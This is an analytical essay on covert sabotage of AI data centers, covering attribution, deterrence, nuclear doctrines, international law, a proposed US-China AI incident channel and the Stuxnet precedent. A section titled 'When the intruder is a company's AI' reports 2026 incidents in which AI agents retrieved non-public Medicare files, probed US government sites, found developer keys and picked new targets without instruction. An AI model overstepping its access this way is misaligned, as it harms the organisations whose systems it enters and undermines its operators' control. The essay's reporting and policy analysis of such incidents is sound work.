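The political scientist Austin Carson, in *Secret Wars* (2018), argues that enemies sometimes help hide each other's military actions because both want to avoid escalation. His best-known example is the air war over Korea. The Soviet Union secretly sent pilots and anti-aircraft crews to fight American forces, and American intelligence soon knew. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) recounts that U.S. agencies wrote in 1951 and 1952 that a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union was under way. The U.S. government kept this secret for about half a century.

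Carson gives two reasons why such silence helps. It protects leaders from hawks at home, who might demand retaliation if they knew. A state that hides its involvement also shows the other side that it cares enough to fight but wants the fight to stay small. This can work even when the secret is badly kept, because a government that knows about an attack can decline to acknowledge it, and a public denial gives it an excuse to do so. A well-known example is Israel's silence after its 2007 strike on Syria.

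A victim of AI sabotage might have the same reasons to keep quiet. If the United States discovered that China had sabotaged a training run, it could fix the weakness, respond in kind and never mention it publicly. The attacker's *e* would then stay low even though the United States had identified the attacker.

Carson has good evidence for the wars he studied, where his explanation fits 12 of 16 interventions in both the outcome and the way leaders reached it. Applying it to AI is harder. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of reviews with a reply by Carson, John Schuessler argues that the great powers were willing to fight these wars in secret because they could tolerate losing them. He doubts that they would show the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. A government that thinks superintelligence will decide its future may also feel that it cannot tolerate losing.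 It might keep quiet about an attack that delayed it by a few weeks, but it would be unlikely to do so after an attack that put it permanently behind.

Dan Reiter, another reviewer, points out that secrecy limits how much an intervention can do. In October 1950 China wanted to drive American forces out of Korea. A small hidden force could not have done that, so China intervened massively and openly, and accepted the risk that the United States would attack its territory. A state that wants to cripple a national AI program may face the same choice, because any attack it could keep secret may be too small to succeed.

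Silence can also hurt leaders politically. Jessica Weeks observes in the roundtable that a democratic leader who hides a response may look weak, and that voters may feel deceived if it leaks. Carson replies that leaders can reassure some hawks in closed briefings to legislators. That would help with Congress, but an AI company's engineers, contractors and customers may still notice that something is wrong.

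In Korea, the people who knew were mainly in armed forces and intelligence services. For a data center, a private security firm may well find the evidence first. Rid and Buchanan note that the security firm Mandiant published a detailed report on a Chinese military hacking unit 15 months before the United States indicted five of the unit's officers. A government cannot keep a rival's secret if a company has already published it. Winter-Levy criticizes Carson for saying little about cyber operations or about how much easier it has become for private investigators to expose covert action.

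### When an attacker wants the victim to know

Attackers sometimes want their role to be known. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, distinguish a clandestine operation, which the attacker hides while preparing and carrying it out, from a covert one, in which the attacker hides its role. Nearly every cyberattack has to be clandestine, because a warning would let the victim fix the vulnerability, but whether to claim credit afterwards is a political choice.

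They expect an attacker to claim credit or stay silent depending largely on whether it needs the victim to do something. Spies and states that only want to break equipment don't, so they have good reasons to keep quiet and preserve their access. A state that wants to coerce its victim has to make threats of further attacks believable, and claiming a past attack shows that it can carry them out. It can claim the attack publicly, which also impresses other countries, or privately, which lets the victim give in without humiliation. Political hacking groups claim credit more readily than states do, because they need to prove themselves and are harder to punish.

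On this account, a government that only wanted to delay a rival's AI would say nothing, but one that wanted the rival to stop would have to tell it, at least privately, that the failures were deliberate and what would end them. Doing so would give up some of the protection that made covert sabotage attractive.

Blackmail is a partial exception. Before the release of *The Interview*, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace threatened Sony and demanded that it withdraw the film. North Korea, the main suspect, denied involvement, but Poznansky and Perkoski still consider the coercion partly successful. Sony knew that the hackers had its files and knew what they wanted, so the threat could work without Sony knowing who they were.

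### Does deterrence need a known attacker?

Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear deterrence worked partly because attribution was clear, and that AI sabotage lacks this clarity. Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits of communication. They also imagine an attack by a swarm of autonomous AIs with no clear operator, and ask whom the victim should punish. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, argue that a developer will fear sabotage whoever is behind it.

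The two sides are largely talking about deterring different people. Wildeford and Delaney are right about saboteurs, because a victim that wants to deter them by punishment has to know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a government deciding whether to race toward superintelligence, because it only has to expect that somebody will wreck the project to be deterred. Anonymity also makes the threat of sabotage more credible, since a state that expects to stay hidden has less to fear from carrying it out.

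But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use sabotage as a signal. They propose that states respond to a dangerous project with gradually stronger interventions, which would show growing alarm, and they suggest that an early disruption could itself show a developer that it had crossed a line. This works only if the developer notices the disruption, recognizes it as deliberate and understands which activity provoked it. The developer must also believe that the attacks will end if it gives up that activity.

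The attacker could add an anonymous demand, as the Sony hackers did. But if the demand was to halt one American research program, most officials in Washington would think they knew where it came from. And if the United States wanted to negotiate, it would need to know whose agreement would stop the attacks. So MAIM can work without attribution as a general warning against racing, but it does not work very well without it as a way to bargain over when sabotage starts and stops.

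### How deniable is an attack with an obvious suspect?

If someone sabotaged an American laboratory on the verge of superintelligence, almost everyone would suspect China, and they would suspect the United States if the laboratory were Chinese. Rid and Buchanan think that political context can considerably shorten the list of suspects when an attack is unclaimed and carefully targeted.

Motive can also mislead investigators. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few local Shia activists carried out the attack on Aramco, but who might still assume that Iran gave the orders, even if the evidence did not support it. The same could happen with AI, because more states and people have a motive than it first seems. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models,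 and that even allies would be gravely worried about a project that might lose control of its AI. Employees could have the same worry, and they have better access. According to Rid and Buchanan, insiders are the most common culprits in the few known cases of deliberate sabotage of industrial control systems.

A state can also hide its role by delegating an attack to non-state agents. *Honing Cyber Attribution* covers this tactic and ways to correct technical methods that misidentify the attacker. Even if investigators identify the hackers with certainty, they may still have to guess who sent them.

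An obvious motive therefore weakens deniability but doesn't eliminate it. The attacker can still deny the sabotage in public, and the victim can accept the denial if it wants to avoid a fight. But a government that wants to respond only has to convince its own leaders, not a court, and a strong motive may do much to convince them.

This also makes it easier for a third state to frame the United States or China. It might hope that the two would exhaust each other, or that a crisis would delay both their AI programs. It could plant Chinese-language clues and work during Beijing's office hours, and American officials would be ready to believe that China was responsible. China would deny it, but it also denied breaking into the U.S. Office of Personnel Management, so few people would believe a true denial.

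Starting a war this way would still be difficult. Technical clues are the easiest part to fake, but to fool an intelligence service that also intercepts messages and has human sources, the third state would need to make it seem that Chinese officials had discussed and approved the attack, or at least leave no sign that anyone else had. It would also risk making enemies of two nuclear powers if they discovered the trick. The danger is greatest when the victim believes it must respond within hours, before its analysts have looked beyond the technical clues.

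### Mistaking an accident for sabotage

There may also be no attacker. Large training runs can fail because of faulty chips, software bugs or unstable power, and a country that fears sabotage will look for it in every failure. If sabotage is rare, even a good test applied to every failure will produce many false alarms.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 in every 100 serious training failures are sabotage. A test flags 90% of the sabotage as suspicious, and it wrongly flags 5% of the accidents. For 1,000 failures the numbers come out like this:

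| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Accident | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 flagged failures, 18 are sabotage, or about 27%. Someone told only that the test catches 90% of sabotage might easily assume that a flagged failure was almost certainly an attack.

The chance that a particular country is responsible is lower still. If leaders are 80% sure that any sabotage would be their main rival's work, the chance that the rival caused a given flagged failure is about 21%. A government that retaliated against the rival after every flag would be punishing it for something it hadn't done nearly four times out of five.

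A second test with the same error rates would raise the 27% to about 87% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two programs that read the same logs would probably make the same mistakes. An intercepted conversation between the attackers would be much better evidence, which is a good reason to wait for other intelligence before acting.

The result also depends on the share of failures that leaders assume are sabotage. During a standoff, they might assume 20 in 100 instead of 2. The same flag from the same test would then mean an 82% chance of sabotage. Their assumption may be reasonable, since a rival has more reason to attack in a crisis, but it may also be wrong.

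### When the intruder is a company's AI

An intrusion can happen without being anyone's policy. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government later released.

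OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, at an address where the public reports security problems. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay, which TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts at 84 days.

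People then disagreed about what had happened. Martin (2026) reports in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's archived code sent visitors to a page that needed no password, so the agent may have just gone where the website directed it. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. But the research group Transluce found from public records that related agents had used genuine attack techniques on other websites during the same period, while doing tasks unrelated to hacking.

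OpenAI agents also behaved unexpectedly on U.S. government websites that summer. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere, and found developer keys at the Department of Education. The incidents did not appear to expose non-public information. Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, in Russian, adds that Transluce also found uncontrolled activity on Justice and Commerce Department sites and could not firmly connect all of it to OpenAI.

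Australia is an American ally, and these agents mostly collected data. The risk would be clearer if the same agent were inside a Chinese government network or the power controls of a Chinese data center. Chinese investigators might correctly trace it to an American company that also works for the Pentagon, then wrongly conclude that the US government had ordered the intrusion. Washington would say that nobody gave the order, but it would say the same about a covert operation. For the first weeks, it might not know what the agent had done, because the company might not know either.

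A state that had attacked could also blame a runaway AI, and the incidents of 2026 make that excuse more believable. Even an attack that a state orders may go beyond what it intended. Il Foglio reports that Unit 42, a security research team, observed a model that failed to break into a target, rated it as low-value and looked for a better one without human instruction. A government could authorize spying on a rival's laboratory and find that its AI agent had damaged something.

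*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three U.S. agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding to rogue AI agents on 16 October 2026. The practices distinguish attacks that an adversary directs from "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent significantly exceeds its limits without instructions from anyone. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* welcomes the distinction but notes that countries still have no common record of these incidents. Such a record would let a foreign government compare a new intrusion with earlier accidents, though it would still have to trust the logs that an American company chose to show it.

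Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times. An early warning from Washington that an American agent had gone astray might prevent a serious misunderstanding. But Washington could send one only if the company responsible for the agent had noticed, and in the Medicare case OpenAI took almost two months to notice.

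## What governments say they would do

The United States, Russia and China have each published the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons. None of these conditions mentions data centers, so an attacker has to guess whether sabotaging one would be covered by wording that officials wrote with other targets in mind.

### The United States

The Pentagon sets out American nuclear policy in an occasional document, the Nuclear Posture Review. The 2010 and 2018 editions both limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances" in defense of the vital interests of the United States, its allies and its partners. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), as quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), added that these circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". It said these include, "but are not limited to", attacks on American, allied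 or partner civilians or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems.

General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the Pentagon had only restated existing policy. Defense News' *Yes a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018) reports that two of the review's main authors said much the same. NTI's analysis calls the addition unprecedented, because the two editions differ so much in what counts as extreme. Both views have merit. A president could already have treated a devastating cyberattack as an extreme circumstance in 2010, but only in 2018 did the Pentagon tell rivals that attacks on infrastructure might count. Neither sentence mentions cyberattacks. The test is how much harm an attack does, whether it uses malware or missiles.

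The Biden administration kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) but dropped the list of examples. The Jakarta Post (2022) reported that the administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first but rejected the idea, partly because some allies are especially vulnerable to non-nuclear attack. A Pentagon fact sheet, *Nuclear Strategy and Policy*, says that nuclear weapons still deter "high consequence attacks of a strategic nature using non-nuclear means", although the bar for using them is very high. The Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* quotes the review's description of these cases as "a narrow range of contingencies".

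In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, disclosed that he was revising the guidance on how the United States would use nuclear weapons. He wants to give the president more options for using tactical weapons, which have lower yields, in a regional war. Newsbomb's *Washington Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's story, adds that the official conditions for nuclear use remain unchanged. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) criticizes the revision, which was still under way in early October, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026). A threat to use one small weapon might be easier to believe than a threat to destroy a city. But Colby wants to persuade China and Russia that Washington would answer nuclear use on a battlefield, which is very different from answering sabotage.

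An attack that destroyed one American campus for training commercial models would cost billions of dollars, but it is hard to call that an extreme circumstance. That description would fit better if the attack also cut off power to a region, or brought down cloud services that hospitals and the armed forces depend on. It would also fit better if the president believed that AI would decide the balance of power, since the president judges what counts as a "vital interest".

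The US government's classification of data centers as critical infrastructure is only limited evidence of how it would respond to an attack on them. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Data centers are not one of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but they fall largely under information technology. (Britain designated data centers explicitly in September 2024.) In June 2021 Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of the 16 sectors and told him they should be off limits to cyberattack. But the list also includes commercial facilities, such as shopping malls and stadiums, and nobody thinks the United States would start a nuclear war over an attack on one of those.

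The United States could also respond with conventional force, and it has been even less specific about when it would. In its 2011 *International Strategy for Cyberspace*, the White House reserved the right to respond to hostile acts in cyberspace with all necessary means, including military ones, but did not list the conditions for doing so.

### Russia

Russia is well behind the United States and China in AI, but it has published the most detailed conditions. Under the nuclear deterrence policy that Putin approved in November 2024, Russia may use nuclear weapons in any of five situations:

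1. It has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory or an ally's.
2. An enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad.
3. An enemy interferes with critical state or military sites whose failure would stop Russia's nuclear forces from retaliating.
4. An enemy attacks Russia or Belarus with conventional weapons in a way that critically threatens their sovereignty or territorial integrity.
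5. It has reliable information that a mass of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons has taken off and is crossing its border.

The third condition is the most likely to cover a cyberattack, because the Russian word for interference (*vozdeystvie*) isn't limited to physical force. But the attack would have to endanger Russia's ability to retaliate, and a data center used to train a chatbot would play no part in that. The condition might apply if the armed forces also ran command systems in the building, which an attacker might not know.

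Until 2024, the fourth condition required a conventional attack to threaten the very existence of the state. The current wording is looser, but it still hardly fits the loss of a data center, and a cyberattack isn't obviously an attack with conventional weapons. The fifth condition concerns the means of attack, whatever the target, so a large drone raid would satisfy it even if every drone was heading for a data center.

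Russia's policy permits but does not require a nuclear response, and the president decides. Russia has not used nuclear weapons over the damage to facilities of Yandex, its largest internet company. A separate 2017 law protects "critical information infrastructure", which covers computer systems and networks in fields such as communications, energy, banking, science and defense. A data center that hosts such systems may well fall under the law, but the law sets security duties for operators and has no bearing on when Russia would go to war.

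### China

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will not be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". It repeated the pledge in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response to any non-nuclear attack on a Chinese data center, whether by missile or malware. China could still respond with conventional missiles or a cyberattack.

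Specialists have long debated whether China would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first under extreme pressure. The hardest case is a conventional attack on its nuclear missiles, because China might lose them if it didn't launch them. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), found that some Chinese strategists saw value in leaving this case ambiguous, since doubt might deter an American attack. A 2004 textbook from China's missile force went further and discussed issuing nuclear threats if a stronger enemy was about to bomb nuclear power stations, large dams or major cities with conventional weapons. In its 2024 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon judged that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened the survival of its nuclear forces, or that did as much strategic harm as a nuclear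 strike.

A cyberattack that reached the networks that control nuclear forces could strain the pledge in the same way, even if the intruder only wanted to spy.

AI infrastructure fits neither case well. A burst dam could kill hundreds of thousands of people within hours, while a ruined training run would kill nobody. To treat them alike, Chinese leaders would have to consider the loss of a future advantage equivalent to mass death. The Pentagon's estimate does not rule that out, but it is a rival's estimate, and military planners have professional reasons to prepare for the worst.

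Chinese regulations in force since September 2021 protect "critical information infrastructure", which the authorities designate in fields such as telecommunications, energy, finance and defense technology, and elsewhere if damage to it could seriously endanger national security or the economy. The definition is broad enough to include a large AI data center. Beijing does not publish the full list, so a foreign attacker would not know for certain which data centers are on it.

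### When the law permits a military response

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. In a 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice treated armed attacks as the gravest uses of force and distinguished them from lesser ones by their "scale and effects".

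The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers that binds no government, applies the same test to cyber operations. It counts one as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber use of force. The lawyers suggest weighing, among other things, how severe the harm is, how quickly and directly it follows, and whether armed forces were involved.

A missile that destroys a data center and kills its staff would qualify as an armed attack. Malware that wrecks the cooling plant would at least be a use of force, because it causes physical damage much as a bomb would. Copying a stored model is espionage, not a use of force. An operation that spoils months of training but leaves every machine intact is harder to classify, because the lawyers could not agree whether severe harm without physical damage can count as an armed attack. France has said since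 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough, and a spoiled training run might cost billions.

The United States has the lowest stated threshold for self-defense, treating any unlawful use of force as an armed attack that can justify it. An attacker that wrecked a cooling plant might believe it had used force without committing an armed attack, but the United States would not accept that distinction. China has resisted spelling out how self-defense applies to cyberspace, arguing that this could turn cyberspace into a battlefield. If China sabotaged American infrastructure, each side could therefore believe the law supported it.

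Self-defense must also be necessary and proportionate, but a victim of covert sabotage may not discover it until months after it ended. Unless the victim could show that further attacks were coming, a military strike at that point would look like a reprisal, which the law forbids. The victim could still try to make the attacker stop through countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be illegal.

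The saboteur's legal position is weaker still. The UN Charter offers little support for Hendrycks and Khoja's suggestion that a bid for dominance may itself be an act of war. Many governments accept self-defense against an imminent armed attack, but training a model is not an attack, however alarming it may be.

Once a war has begun, a data center is a lawful target only if it is a military objective. Under the usual definition, from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, it must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data center that processes drone footage for an army meets both conditions. If the same building also serves banks and hospitals, most lawyers would still call it a military objective, but the attacker must take precautions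 and call off the strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive.

A center that only trains civilian models is normally protected. An attacker might argue that its "purpose", meaning its intended future use, is military because the government plans to give the finished model to the armed forces. The protocol doesn't specify how firm those plans must be. The United States, which never ratified the protocol, also accepts attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, and these could include AI companies that earn a large part of the national income. Most of the Tallinn lawyers thought that data is not legally an "object", so the ban on attacking civilian objects might not prohibit erasing a model's files. Several governments disagree.

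### How far the nuclear umbrella reaches

Companies also build AI infrastructure abroad, which raises the question of whether the United States would fight to defend it. Extended deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella, is a nuclear power's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States has made very different promises to the countries that host data centers or make chips.

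| Location | American commitment | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members | Article 5 (1949): an armed attack on one is an attack on all | Could trigger Article 5, case by case (2014) |
| Japan | 1960 treaty: both countries act against an armed attack on territory Japan administers | Could count as an armed attack in some circumstances (2019) |
| South Korea | 1953 treaty: both countries act against an armed attack | The alliance extends to cyberspace, with details left for discussion (2023) |
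| Qatar | 2025 executive order: an armed attack, including on critical infrastructure, threatens American security | No specific commitment |
| Other Gulf states | Defense partnerships without a treaty duty to fight | No specific commitment |
| Taiwan | 1979 law: arms sales and "grave concern" over coercion, without a duty to fight | No specific commitment |

Even Article 5 of the NATO treaty, the strongest of these promises, commits each ally only to "such action as it deems necessary", which could be a bombing campaign or a team of network engineers. NATO members added in 2021 that a series of smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. An attacker therefore can't rely on keeping each attack small, but the allies would still have to agree that the attacks were large enough in total.

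The US commitment to defend Japan and South Korea explicitly includes nuclear weapons. Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, reaffirmed in August 2026 that Japan relies on the US nuclear umbrella alongside its own forces, according to Mail.ru News' *Пентагон пересматривает ядерную доктрину США*. But the two governments mainly have in mind a nuclear or conventional attack by North Korea or China. If a data center near Osaka lost power for a week, Japan might not even ask for military help.

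The Gulf is the most awkward case because the United States has a lot at stake there but has promised little. American companies are planning some of the world's largest AI campuses in the United Arab Emirates, which has no mutual defense treaty with the United States. War has already damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. The US executive order on Qatar's security, unusually, names critical infrastructure, but the Senate never approved it and a later president could revoke it. Washington has for decades deliberately left open whether it would fight for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The 2018 review listed attacks on the infrastructure of "partners" among the extreme circumstances in which the United States might consider using nuclear weapons, so its wording covered even these places. It seems very unlikely that anyone in Beijing or Tehran took that as a promise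 to protect a data center.

A state's promise to defend an ally is harder to believe than its promise to defend itself, because it would be risking its own cities for someone else's losses. Charles de Gaulle asked in 1961 whether the Americans would trade New York for Paris, and an AI campus in Abu Dhabi is worth much less to them than Paris. The host government may also want to stay out of a war between its partners, so the UAE might prefer to call the damage an accident. Under the Nicaragua judgment, another state can fight in collective self-defense only if the victim declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for help.

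Defense treaties protect territory, so a treaty with Japan covers a data center there whoever owns the chips inside. In a country without a treaty, American ownership may be the only reason for the United States to respond. Ownership gives the United States an interest in the site, especially if it holds a copy of the best American model, but a president would have to explain to voters why soldiers should die for a company's foreign property. In November 2026, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carries this out, more of the infrastructure will be in the United States, where a threat to defend it is most believable.

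### The channel for AI incidents

Governments use doctrine and treaties to warn rivals in advance what might happen, but they also need a way to talk once something has gone wrong. American and Chinese officials first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed it for the first time within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and set the next exchange for "by November", while Beijing set it for "in November". The governments also agreed to speed up work on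 military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The United States and China did not define an incident for their planned AI incident channel or say who would answer the phone. An investor told AFP that those are "the real questions", in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche doubts that either government would know how to convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. In the Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 reports from people close to the negotiations that time was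 short in September and the two sides left the specifics for November. 玉渊谭天 wants them to settle what counts as a major risk, how quickly each must report, what information they share, and what happens if one of them fails to report.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against its risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would be an important limit, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that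 neither government put it in writing.

The formal US-China dialogue on AI was due separately. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gives 27 November as the agreed date. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as scheduled. Whether the delegations met is unconfirmed.

A working channel would help most with accidents, where both sides want the truth to come out. It would help less with covert sabotage, since the attacker could use it to lie. But the victim could still use it to say privately that it knows who was responsible and will respond if the attacks continue, without making a public accusation that might force it to retaliate. The United States set up a channel like this with Russia in 2013 for cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used it in 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election.

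An AI channel between Washington and Beijing would also work only if both sides answered calls. After American pilots shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to see such calls as a favor it can withhold to show displeasure, so the channel would be least reliable in the crises where both countries most needed it.

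### Why declarations are weak evidence

Governments write these declarations for their rivals to read. The Pentagon's fact sheet describes the 2022 policy as one that "complicates adversary decision making", and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, those decisions include whether to launch non-nuclear strategic attacks. A government that would never use nuclear weapons over a cyberattack therefore has good reason not to reveal that.

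Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders see a 10% chance that Washington would answer major sabotage of a data center with military force. If Washington were willing to use force, it would certainly declare publicly that force was an option. If there were an 80% chance that it would declare this even when unwilling, the declaration should raise the Chinese estimate only to about 12%.

China's no-first-use pledge, by contrast, is meant to reassure, but a government that intended to break it would make it too. How leaders prepare their forces is better evidence of what they would do. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a first strike slow to prepare and the pledge easier to believe. The Pentagon now thinks that China is preparing part of its force to launch as soon as it detects incoming missiles. Such a launch would be compatible with the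 pledge if the incoming missiles were nuclear, but officers with a few minutes to decide might not be able to tell whether they were.

Declarations are somewhat more informative about what a government is prepared to defend in public. American officials considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first but decided against it, evidently to keep the option of responding to some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. A president who named a particular data center as protected would reveal more, because failing to respond to an attack on it would be embarrassing.

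A saboteur that relied on nuclear doctrine alone could underestimate the risk of war. The "very high bar" for nuclear use suggests that wrecking a data center would not bring a nuclear strike. But none of the three governments has published a comparable account of when it would respond with conventional missiles, and a major war could start with those.

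## Stuxnet and other sabotage of weapons programs

Governments rarely announce how they would respond to sabotage, but several have experienced it. The closest precedents for an attack on AI infrastructure are attempts to slow a rival's nuclear or missile program. In those cases too, a government feared that a technology would shift the balance of power and had to decide whether sabotage was worth the risk of war. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

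### How the damage passed for ordinary faults

Enrichment concentrates the type of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, for use in power stations or, at higher levels, in bombs. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz used centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed, linked in groups of 164 called cascades. Iran's basic model, the IR-1, broke often. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that, according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant, up to 10% could fail in a year. A saboteur could hide a good deal of damage among these routine failures.

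Most specialists believe the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, though neither has admitted it. An early version, apparently active by late 2007, closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that this could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. The code also took over the monitoring system, so the operators saw nothing unusual on their screens.

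A later version of Stuxnet made the centrifuges spin too fast for a few minutes, left them alone for about a month, and then slowed them sharply. The centrifuges that broke were of a kind that had always been prone to breaking. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that Iran had mistakenly blamed faulty parts and incompetence, and had dismissed some of its own staff. The dismissals did some further damage to the program.

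The heaviest losses seem to have come between November 2009 and late January 2010, when Iran disconnected 11 cascades, or 1,804 centrifuges, in one section. Albright and colleagues inferred the now famous figure of about 1,000 broken centrifuges from inspectors' counts. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 then installed. They did not say for certain that Stuxnet was the cause. Poor manufacturing could have caused the failures, but it would not explain why the machines had run for so long first. The normal motor speed in Stuxnet's code almost exactly matched the IR-1 centrifuge's, but nobody outside Iran could confirm that Natanz used the motor controls the code was written to target.

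Stuxnet then spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010 (Maschmeyer 2021, *The Subversive Trilemma*). That November, the head of Iran's nuclear agency said that Westerners had sent a virus more than a year earlier and that Iran had stopped it before it did any harm. But within days President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. That month Iran also briefly stopped enriching uranium at Natanz without explaining why. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*) could not establish whether Stuxnet was the cause.

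### How much time Stuxnet gained

Sanger reported that Obama administration officials estimated that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but that other experts doubted it. Output at Natanz gives the doubters some support, since production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were breaking. Hundreds of new machines soon replaced the lost ones, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of a *Washington Post* report.

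In February 2011, Albright and his co-authors concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not stopped the stockpile from growing, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). A program can grow and still be behind where it would have been without sabotage. Later that year, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) noted that Iran had also switched off many centrifuges that were not broken.

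According to the same February analysis, quoted by the Iran Times, Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. It had installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to routine breakage, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Replacing the 1,000 that Stuxnet destroyed would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve. If that estimate is right, the loss hurt Iran mainly because it could not easily buy more materials, and a wealthy AI developer with access to new chips might recover faster.

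Arquilla, in *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?*, thinks that Stuxnet may have dissuaded Israel from bombing Natanz and so left time for the 2015 nuclear deal. But he adds that Iran quadrupled its deployed centrifuges after the attack. That seems high if he is counting from the 2009 peak, since Iran had just under 20,000 installed when it signed the deal, a little more than twice that peak. Iran was also expanding the plant before Stuxnet, so we cannot treat all the growth as a reaction to it.

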